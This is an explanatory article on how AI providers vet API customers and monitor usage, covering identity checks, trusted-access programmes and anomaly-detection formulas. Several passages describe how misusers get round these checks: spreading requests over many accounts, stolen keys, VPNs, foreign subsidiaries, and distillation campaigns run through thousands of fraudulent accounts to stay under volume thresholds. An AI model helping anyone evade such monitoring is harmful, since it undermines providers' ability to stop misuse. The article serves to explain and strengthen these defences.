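# Know-your-customer checks and API usage review by AI model providers

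## What customer review is and where it came from

Companies that run large AI models sell access to them over the internet and review the customers who buy it. They try to learn who each customer is, what the customer does with the model, and whether that use follows the company's rules. Some of the methods come from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and whether their activity matches what they said they would do.

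A typical case might begin with a jump in traffic. A small company's travel-planning app, built on a provider's model, sends 20,000 requests on an ordinary day, but one night it sends 140,000. The provider can't tell the cause from the request count alone. A newspaper may have praised the app, or a programming error may be making it repeat every request until an answer comes back. A thief may have the company's credentials. The company may also have begun to resell its access to strangers, or to collect the model's answers to train its own model.

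To find out which it is, the provider can use the details it collected when the company opened its account, which may be only a name, an email address and a payment card. Its software monitors traffic continuously and flags the jump because it differs from the customer's past usage. An analyst then investigates where the requests come from, which models they use and perhaps what they contain. If the records don't settle the matter, the provider can ask the company what happened. It then decides whether to do nothing, send a warning, slow the account down or close it. The company can appeal, and in a grave case the provider may report what it found to the police or another authority. The order can vary, since a provider that fears serious harm may cut off access before asking questions.

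### How API access works

An application programming interface (API) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The provider gives the customer a key, a secret string of characters that the software attaches to every request. The provider's servers check the key, run the model, return the answer and add the use to the bill. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues pointed out in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) that providers that charge by use already have to count it, which gives them a starting point for spotting misuse. This count covers a request's metadata (its time, size, account and network address), not its text.

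The customer is whoever holds and pays for the account, and is often not the person typing. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow a customer to build the API into an application and offer it to "End Users". When a travel company does this, the provider knows the company, but its 50,000 travellers all reach the model through one account. If one of them uses the app's text box to write phishing emails, those requests arrive under the company's API key, mixed in with the other travellers' requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommend that customers attach safety identifiers to their requests. These are stable codes, usually hashed (scrambled so that nobody can easily read the name behind them), that let the provider tell one end user from another. Because the customer assigns the identifiers, they are only as reliable as the customer's own records.

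All this depends on the provider running the model on its own machines. If a developer instead publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, anyone can copy them and run the model themselves. The developer then cannot see their requests or take the model back. OpenAI (2020) gave this loss of control as one of three reasons for selling access to its text model GPT-3 instead of releasing it. It also said that sales would pay for research and that few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, similarly noted that a cloud company can shut off a customer's access to a chip at any time, while an exporter cannot recall one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposed that people should reach the most capable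 systems only through hosted or similarly structured access that is tied to an identity, logged and revocable, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

Open-weight models limit what customer review can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that oversight built around large hosting companies doesn't cover these models, and that people who can train a model further can remove its built-in safeguards. If a downloadable model can do what a banned customer wants, the ban only denies them whatever extra quality the hosted model offered.

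### Know-your-customer checks in banking

In the United States, know-your-customer checks are based on the Bank Secrecy Act. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, enforces the act. The checks have three parts.

A bank must identify its customer and verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of it, plus one individual who controls it, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank need not investigate the ownership structure itself and may rely on what the company's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

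The second part, due diligence, varies with the customer's risk. The bank has to understand what the account is for. The type of account may be enough to explain this for a low-risk customer, but the bank collects more information about a riskier one, which can include the activity the customer expects. FinCEN wants banks to use this information to set a baseline, such as the usual number of deposits in a month, so that unusual activity stands out later. Under CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, an international standard on customer due diligence, an institution that cannot complete the checks should refuse the account or end the relationship, and consider filing a report.

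Continuous monitoring comes next. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the current text of the federal regulation, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on certain transactions of $5,000 or more. The bank must report a transaction linked to crime or to evasion of the rules. It must also report one that is out of character for the customer or has no apparent lawful purpose, if it has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect yet, and it may not tell the customer about the report.

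The travel company's case fits this last test rather well, with a baseline, a departure from it and a search for an innocent explanation. Banks and model providers also share a blind spot. FinCEN does not generally require a bank that serves another financial institution to collect information on that institution's clients, and a model provider that sells to a reseller (a business that buys access and sells it on) may likewise not know who the final user is. Egan and Heim describe "structuring", which means splitting up cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 mark at which banks must report them. An API customer can spread requests over several accounts to avoid scrutiny in the same way.

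Model providers differ from banks in their legal duties. A bank is required by law to report its suspicions to an agency by a deadline, and is legally protected when it does. A model provider mostly acts under a contract it wrote, so it chooses what to look for and how much proof it needs. This freedom can help customers, since a provider may explain its suspicions to them, while a bank must keep its report secret. It also means that two providers can treat the same conduct quite differently.

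A bank sees the amount, date and parties of a transaction and has to guess at its purpose, whereas a model provider may see the customer's work itself, such as unreleased source code, a question about a medical test or a draft contract. This gives the provider better evidence, but it is also much more intrusive. Ansari observes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy directly, in a way that overseeing training runs does not. He adds that KYC for training deals with large, identifiable customers who book long computing jobs, whereas KYC for an API must handle huge numbers of small requests, many of which software generates automatically. Reading a request also does not always reveal its purpose. A request to find the flaw in a piece of software can read the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from someone who wants to break into it.

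### From advance approval to self-service

When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it admitted only customers and uses that it had approved. Every application also had to pass a production review before going live. According to OpenAI's description that September, reviewers asked whether the company supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. They worried more about open-ended tools that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt than about tools with a narrow topic, short outputs or a human check.

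By late September 2020, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020). Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 live apps, tens of thousands of developers and 4.5 billion generated words a day. A small team could review the designs of 300 apps by hand before approving them, but only software could keep up with their use. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading a single day's output would have taken 37,500 people.

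OpenAI ended its approval system in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list in the countries it served but kept the review before launch (OpenAI, 2021). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists two later changes. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with the rules. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications at all and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead. According to a notice that a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, the company expected the new method to prevent more misuse and reduce friction for developers.

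There was some evidence for that expectation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that staff had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, and that the misuse often differed from what they had feared. They had prepared for political disinformation, but they also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had capped output length to hinder long propaganda texts, but a pilot study showed that such caps had little effect on violations. In a review before launch, reviewers can ask only about dangers they have thought of. The waiting list was also in force for about seventeen of the twenty-one months the report covers, so vetting evidently had not kept every abuser out. We don't know how many it did keep out, because the company gave no count of rejected applicants and did not say when the hundreds it stopped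 had joined.

In March 2023, OpenAI offered a weaker argument for ending the review. *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* credited better automated monitoring for the change, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had approved the overwhelming majority of apps anyway. A high approval rate would be expected if the vetting was useless, but also if it worked by deterrence, with spammers staying away and honest developers tightening their designs before they applied. OpenAI did not give the share of approved apps that later broke the rules, which would decide between these explanations.

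Since 2025 vetting has partly returned, for particular models and kinds of customer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) set out how a developer might give cyber defenders access to powerful models. The defender applies, and for higher levels of access names the intended use and the staff involved. The developer or a third party runs KYC checks. Users then log in with hardware security keys, and the approval may need regular renewal. Giving vetted customers models or functions that others cannot use is called trusted access. By August 2026 OpenAI was selling one such arrangement, Daybreak Red, which according to the company's *Changelog* offers models for penetration testing and exploit validation only to customers it has separately approved. Vetting can also depend on volume of use, as in a company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which provides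 for KYC screening of "users with high output needs".

The newest requirement, in effect since 20 November 2026, is OpenAI's prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, and for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. An ordinary application that uses a model does not need this approval. The travel company, which would have faced a production review in 2020, could now launch without one, and the provider would look closely only if its traffic stood out.

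### What providers look for

Some of the misuse a provider looks for would harm people other than the provider and its customer. OpenAI, for example, bans the use of its services for developing weapons, malicious cyber activity, fraud, scams and impersonation. A provider would have these safety reasons even if it had no competitors or shareholders. Providers also look for fraud against themselves. A customer who pays with a stolen card or opens fifty accounts to collect free credit costs the company money, though the same behavior can also be a sign that someone is hiding a worse purpose.

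A provider may exclude a country because sanctions forbid the sale, because it fears what the state there would do with the model, or because serving the market is not worth the trouble. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still could not get access when OpenAI dropped its waiting list in 2021. Location is at best a rough guide to conduct. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors who appeared to operate from China, but it focuses on their activities, which were an apparent surveillance operation and the production of anti-American articles in Spanish.

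When someone steals a customer's API key, the thief's requests run up the customer's bill. They also pass every identity check, because the provider's file describes the key's owner, so only a change in behaviour can reveal the theft. Investigating that change serves a commercial purpose by protecting the customer from the bill, and a safety purpose by catching whoever is hiding behind a respectable name. Rate limits also serve both purposes. OpenAI introduced them partly to combat spam, and its staff wrote in *Lessons learned* that they also helped customers control their spending.

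Safety and commercial reasons for reviewing customers are hardest to separate in cases of distillation, where someone trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires part of its ability at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI defends its ban by arguing that training on its outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards that went with them. That risk is real, but the ban covers models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own. It therefore applies to a rival model with excellent safeguards but, taken by itself, not to a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI's products. A customer suspected of distillation has to explain itself to a company with a commercial stake in the answer, and no outside body sets the standard of proof.

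## Checking who the customer is before granting access

A customer can usually open an API account without showing an identity document. Identity checks tend to come later, when the customer asks for a particular model or function, or when something about the account prompts the provider to check.

### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a check that gave customers who passed it access to its advanced models and some extra API functions, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Someone at the customer organisation had to present a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and not every organisation would qualify, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models*. OpenAI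 said it introduced the check because "a small minority of developers" intentionally broke its usage policies.

*FAQ*, a developer's guide on OpenAI's forum, lists what unverified customers could not use. They had no access to the o3 reasoning models or the Sora 2 video generator, and new unverified accounts had no access to GPT-5. Unverified customers also could not receive answers from several models as they were being written (streaming), or get reasoning summaries from any reasoning model. Streaming is hardly dangerous in itself, though a provider that streams an answer cannot check the whole of it first. Reasoning summaries are useful for distillation. So the check may have protected OpenAI's commercial interests as well as the public.

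OpenAI now has two checks, described in its *API Organization Verification*, and a product may require either or both. For the identity check, a person signs in to the account that received the verification request, photographs a physical, unexpired government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Scans, screenshots and mobile driving licences don't count. The check compares the selfie with the portrait on the ID, and the ID's details with those of the account. Developers have posted that Persona, a San Francisco identity-checking company, runs this step for OpenAI.

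For the business check, the applicant gives the organisation's legal name and address, a tax or registration number if asked, and information about what the organisation does or how it plans to use OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for official documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the organisation. It may compare the submission with official registration or tax records and screen the organisation for compliance risks. It then approves the submission, declines it or asks for more information.

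OpenAI's present rules are stricter than its 90-day rule of 2025. One person can now verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries to verify several may lose access. Approval for one product or model does not necessarily carry over to another. A customer that fails verification keeps its existing access. The notice may include an option to retry or appeal, but OpenAI staff cannot manually override the result, and the company gives no further details about a decision.

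### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also uses Persona. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that a verification prompt may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. This wording lets the company ask almost anyone to verify their identity. The check Anthropic described in June 2026 was only for individuals. The current check also covers organisations, which supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. The person applying for the organisation still has to hold up a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie.

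Persona collects and keeps the images, which Anthropic's staff can view when they need to, for example to review an appeal. Someone who fails the check gets several more attempts and can then fill in a help form, which Anthropic promises to review.

Press coverage in the summer of 2026 concerned consumer accounts. Anthropic's new privacy policy, in force since 8 July, has a section on verification data that applies only to those accounts and not to the developer platform, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reported a company spokesperson as saying that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. The ID check gives these users a way to keep an account they might otherwise lose. We can't tell from this statement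 how often API customers have to show an ID.

### What a verified identity proves

Passing an identity check is evidence that someone with an apparently genuine document and a matching face completed the check for this account. Passing a business check is also evidence that the company exists and that the person is allowed to act for it. Neither result is reliable if the verification process fails. OpenAI, for example, admitted an error in its verification of individual security researchers, withdrew access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again.

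The main benefit is that verified accounts are hard to replace. Anyone can get a new email address in minutes, but few people have a second passport. Under the 2025 rule, the fraudster from the previous section would have had to wait 90 days between verifications, or about twelve years in all, to verify all fifty accounts with a single ID. Under the present rule, they would need 49 other people to lend their documents and faces. A ban therefore hurts a verified customer more, and a person who has handed over their real name has more reason to fear an investigation. This holds only for whatever the check protects, since a banned customer may still be able to open an unverified account and use the ungated models.

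An identity check is much less useful for judging intent, since a person planning a first crime can have a valid passport and a clean record. Checking the travel company's director also gives the provider no information about her travellers, or about a thief who later steals the API key. A reseller's director can pass the same check.

### Vetting the use as well as the user

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a fuller review for models with dangerous capabilities, with one policy on uses and another on users.

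Under this proposal, the developer first decides which uses justify access by weighing their benefits against the ways someone could cause harm. Each applicant then submits a statement of intended use, as scientists submit protocols for risky research to a university review body. To vet the applicant, the developer could ask for a government ID, search the news and lists of known terrorists, and review the applicant's past queries. The proposal borrows from banking and from gene synthesis, where US guidance recommends that companies verify that a customer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

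Customers may not use a model the way they said they would, so Shah and colleagues would have the developer keep comparing actual use with stated use. Warning signs would include higher usage than expected and a change in the account's ownership. The developer might also test a customer's training data before allowing fine-tuning, since fine-tuning could give the model a dangerous ability after the review.

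A developer can enforce the result of a customer check in two ways. It can give everyone the same model and check for permission only when a request involves a dangerous capability. Or it can offer the public a model without that capability and put the full one behind a separate, secured connection. The first option lets more people use the stronger model but, unlike the second, depends on the developer recognising every dangerous request.

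### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Providers have gone furthest with such vetting in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. Ordinary versions of the models refuse many security requests, but vetted customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's equivalent programme has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, as described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

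| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | What applicants show |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Identity or organisation details and planned work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Similar information, for a separate approval |
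| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Verified identity or business, planned work, basic account security |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Proof of an established testing team, stricter security, background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test such systems, and what the tier below doesn't allow |

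OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last criterion measures usefulness more than trustworthiness, and it may favour large, well-known defenders. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. An individual who wants Blue must be an adult, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI says they must also protect the account with a physical security key.

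Anthropic's evidence list is more specific. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a recent client reference, work order or test report. Anthropic wants sources it can check itself, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government and sets no target time for them.

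Such evidence shows that a team exists and does this kind of work, which is much more than a passport shows, but it can't show what a member of that team will do next month. Partly for this reason, both companies tie their approvals to something narrower than the customer.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limits a Blue approval to the authorised person or service, the workspace or API organisation and project, the model, and the product the customer uses to access it. An owner of the organisation must then turn on access for a named project. If the travel company's security staff were approved, their project could get fewer refusals, but a traveller using the app would still get the usual ones.

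The approval a customer needs also depends on the model. With Blue approval, OpenAI relaxes refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red for relaxed refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires a separate approval, and requests to it must come from network addresses that the customer has listed in advance.

Anthropic grants approval to the organisation, and an administrator assigns it to workspaces, which are separate areas of an account with their own members. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that assigned workspaces lose access while the organisation is over its seat limit. In the two higher tiers, the customer may add only people from the team named in its application.

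Some of these conditions limit the use of stolen API keys. For Defense Access on its developer console, Anthropic currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026 it will accept no API keys there, and it already requires customers in the higher tiers to turn them off. OpenAI's address list also limits their use, because a stolen key does not work from the thief's own computer. Other conditions rely on the applicant's word. An applicant for Red Team Access declares that it runs background checks and controls its staff's devices, but this declaration is weaker evidence than a setting that Anthropic can inspect.

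Customers can also get access through a cloud company that hosts the model. *Asymmetry by Design* anticipated that such companies might need their own technical infrastructure for these schemes. For example, most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can't join Anthropic's programme because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default.

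### Customers of the approved customer

A security firm may want to use its privileges for clients, which again leaves the provider unable to see the end users. OpenAI's standard approval forbids resale and any use in customer-facing products. Approved partners are an exception and can build the models into security products and services, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

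Anthropic approves each service or product separately. It accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and review what the client receives, and some defensive products that give clients no control over the model. It does not yet approve products that let clients write prompts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards an attack, whereas someone who receives only a finished patch has much less opportunity to do harm. Anthropic can therefore serve people it has never vetted, as long as the product prevents them from accessing the model directly.

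The same post describes how Anthropic widened access to Mythos, its most capable class of models for cybersecurity. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. In August it began adding Mythos 5 to defensive tools. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply for the newest version through the verification programmes. Individuals can now qualify too, because Defense Access is open to them and includes Mythos models.

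Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Vetting therefore determines which safeguards apply to a customer, much as in the first of DeepMind's two designs.

### Trusted access for biology

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to verify its identity and the applicant's affiliation, and to describe research that fits its mission. The organisation also declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. In effect, OpenAI delegates part of the monitoring to the institution, which can see who is in the laboratory and what they are working on.

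This programme covers OpenAI's general models, and customers apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. OpenAI also offers select institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. Researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological requests models refuse, recommends that verified scientists under institutional oversight have access to some restricted material. It recommends that models withhold other restricted material from almost everyone, and that limits on the most dangerous pathogens stay even for verified researchers. It also observes that other fields already verify people by institutional affiliation, but that nobody has done so systematically for AI and biology.

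### Excluded countries and owners

Some customers are ineligible because of their location, whatever evidence they provide. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may block customers who use the API or offer access to it anywhere else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that someone who opened an account at home may have trouble using it while traveling. Determined customers can evade the restriction with VPNs, which hide a user's real network address. Shah and colleagues note that a provider may have to prohibit VPNs before it can rely on location.

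A company can get around a country restriction by opening a subsidiary abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. A Singapore firm with a 60 percent Chinese parent is therefore excluded, but one with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder may still be eligible unless the shareholder controls it by other means.

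Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It also feared that these companies would use distillation to compete with American firms. An executive said the rule cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That loss suggests the rule was not only meant to protect the business, although keeping rivals away from the model's answers also has commercial value.

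The rule is also difficult to apply because the business details Anthropic lists for verification (name, address and registration number) don't show who owns the parent company. Anthropic has to find the owners in public registers or ask about them separately.

Nationality is even harder to verify. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the order. Neither a network address nor a company's registration number shows a person's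 nationality. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to check the passport of every person using the models, including its customers' end users.

### Objections from customers

Developers complain most about checks that fail for no evident reason. In *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*, a company reported that an employee had started the check but the authorised representative had scanned his or her own ID. The faces didn't match, the check failed, and no owner of the account could restart it. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (2026), another customer reported being locked out after software misidentified the language of a document. Both accounts come from the customers alone, but OpenAI's staff acknowledged similar problems. In *"Verify Organization" Issue*, OpenAI_Support (2025) replied that the company was investigating one set of reports, and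 two days later vb (2025) told the forum that the team had deployed another fix. One complaint thread had drawn 8,551 views by April 2026, but a failure rate can't be calculated from that figure without knowing how many customers passed.

OpenAI's usual reply is that unverified customers can keep using what they already have access to. This helps the travel company if an older model runs its app well enough. It did not help the customer with the language problem, who wanted verification because the newer models required it. OpenAI does not say why it withholds the details of a refusal. A full explanation could teach a forger what to fix, but a customer whose photograph was blurred only needs to be told that. An Anthropic customer in that position can at least ask for help through a form.

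Both providers reject temporary paper IDs and digital IDs, so a person whose passport has expired, or who carries a driving licence only on a phone, has to get another document first. Others have accepted documents but don't want to share them, or images of their faces, with Persona. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes this reaction among Claude users. Anthropic says it asks only for the minimum needed to verify someone.

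The burden is heavier for small security firms. A firm founded six months ago cannot use Anthropic's route for small testers, however good its people are, and would need an accreditation or a published discovery instead. Anthropic eases this by giving applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it considers the rest, and by letting them reapply after seven days. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the larger worry that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Partner products spread some of the benefit, but the provider also chooses the partners. A refused firm may have to compete with an approved one, and it can ask only the company that refused it to reconsider.

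## Detecting usage that needs a closer look

Once a customer has access, the provider has to judge the customer by how it uses the API. Software picks out the few customers that analysts should look at. It can search for unusual amounts of use, harmful content, or both.

### From billing records to warning signs

Javadi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge proposed a design for such software in 2020. An Operational Monitor collects the data a provider already needs to send bills and manage its servers. An Audit Informer takes the relevant data and derives further information, such as a profile of each customer's typical use. A Misuse Detector analyses the results and raises an alert when it finds signs of possible misuse.

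They sorted the data into three classes and used face recognition as their example. The classes also fit language models:

| Class of data | Face recognition | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transaction data | Time and network address, image sent, faces found | Time, size and network address, prompt, answer |
| By-products of processing | Numerical encoding of a face | The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes |
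| Derived data | Model of typical usage | A customer's median daily use |

A provider can tell from the time, size and address of requests that a customer's use has changed, but it needs the other data to find out what the customer is doing.

The detector looks for two kinds of indicator. Specific indicators cover risks the provider has foreseen. A high rate of face-detection requests, or images containing many faces, could point to mass surveillance. Repeated searches for one face could mean a customer is tracking somebody. A customer that keeps detecting placards and faces in the same images may be monitoring protests. For a language model, a specific indicator might be a series of questions about nerve agents.

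Behavioural indicators can be used without specifying in advance what the misuse will be. The software compares a customer's usage with its own past usage or with that of similar customers, and flags a departure from either. Javadi and colleagues gave the example of a customer that suddenly uses face recognition far more than before, or combines it with a service the customer had never used. Comparing customers with each other works only if most of them behave properly, because a misuser looks normal in a group where misuse is common.

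The two comparisons also produce different errors. When a provider releases a new model, many customers' use jumps on the same day, so each jump is unusual for that customer but in line with other customers' use. A new account has no past, so the provider has to compare it with other customers or use fixed limits. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies monitor signals that don't depend on an account's history: new accounts that immediately use the maximum, the ratio of subscriptions to usage, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

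The Cambridge paper presented its design as a concept, without thresholds or test results, and warned that usage patterns would often indicate only possible misuse. A provider using the design has to decide how large a departure must be before an analyst reviews it.

### Measuring a spike

Suppose the travel company uses 18, 20, 21, 19, 22, 20 and 23 million tokens on seven successive days, and 140 million on the eighth. (A token is a short piece of text, and providers usually charge by the token.) A robust score measures how unusual the eighth day is:

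z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the day's use, and the median is the middle value of the earlier days' use, which is 20. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the middle value of the earlier days' distances from that median (2, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 3), which is 1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The day's use is 120 above the median, so the score is 120 / 1.4826, or about 81. A provider might set its alarm at 3.5.

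The more familiar score uses the mean and the standard deviation, but a single extreme day inflates both. If the provider calculates them from all eight days, the mean is 35, the standard deviation is 42 and the spike scores only 2.5. No spike among eight values can score higher than that, however large, so an alarm set at 3.5 would never go off. The spike's robust score, calculated from the same eight days, is still about 54.

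The robust score has its own weaknesses. If a customer uses the same amount every day, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the provider has to set a minimum value for the MAD. A business that is quiet at weekends will appear to spike every Monday unless the provider compares each Monday with earlier Mondays. A hobbyist who goes from 20,000 tokens to 140,000 can get the same score as the travel company, though the increase hardly matters, so the alarm should also require a minimum amount of use.

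A slow rise is harder to catch. Suppose the company's daily use starts at 20 million tokens and grows by half a million each day. If the provider recalculates the baseline from the previous seven days, the median is always 2 million below the current day's use and the MAD is 1 million, so the score stays at 1.35. After 240 days the company would be using 140 million tokens a day without having set off an alarm.

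A cumulative-sum test catches this growth by adding up small departures from a fixed baseline:

S(today) = the larger of 0 and S(yesterday) + z − k

The allowance k absorbs ordinary variation, and the alarm sounds when S passes a limit h. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and the original week as the baseline, the slow rise looks like this:

| Day of the rise | Use (million tokens) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
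| 2 | 21.0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 1.69 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 23.0 | 2.02 | 4.24 |
| 7 | 23.5 | 2.36 | 6.11 |

The alarm sounds on the seventh day, although no single day has come near 3.5. With the same fixed baseline, the daily test would not trigger an alarm until the eleventh day. The cumulative test also triggers an alarm for every business that is doing well, so the provider has to reset the baseline whenever it accepts that growth is genuine.

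A high score on either test shows that the customer's use has changed, but not why. The travel company would score 81 whether the change came from a newspaper praising its app or from someone using its stolen API key.

### What caused the spike

To tell the causes apart, the provider needs further signals, and most causes have an innocent or guilty double:

| Cause | What tends to set it apart | What can look the same |
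|---|---|---|
| Product launch | Many new end users, each with ordinary use and varied requests | A reseller taking on new clients |
| Batch job | One template applied to many documents, from the usual network address, ending when the documents run out | Data collection for distillation |
| Runaway agent (a program that lets a model act by itself, stuck in a loop) | Nearly identical requests or repeated errors, around the clock, from one process | An automated test left running |
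| Stolen key | New addresses, countries, models or hours, while the usual traffic continues | A move to a new cloud host |
| Abusive end user | One safety identifier behind much of the rise, or behind most of the harmful requests | A very keen user |
| Data collection for distillation | A narrow set of valuable skills, repetitive prompts, coordination with other accounts | A company testing the model on thousands of questions |

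Providers already combine some of these signals. According to OpenAI's *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'*, a ChatGPT user may get an alert after a sudden spike in activity, a login from an unexpected place or device, or more simultaneous logins than usual. These alerts are for consumer accounts. An API key has no login, and a company may use one key on hundreds of servers, so the provider has to learn which IP addresses are normal for that customer.

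Distillation is especially hard to recognise from one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic looked for a massive volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that would be valuable for training a model. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

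The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account over the full length of the campaigns. The travel company sends 30 times that many requests on an ordinary day. A volume test on each account would probably have missed a typical fraudulent account, though some may have been much busier. Anthropic found shared payment methods and synchronised timing among DeepSeek's accounts, which a provider can notice only by comparing accounts.

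Timing can also mislead reviewers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. That is a striking change in one customer's history, but many honest developers also switch to a new model on its first day.

### Classifiers and account-level thresholds

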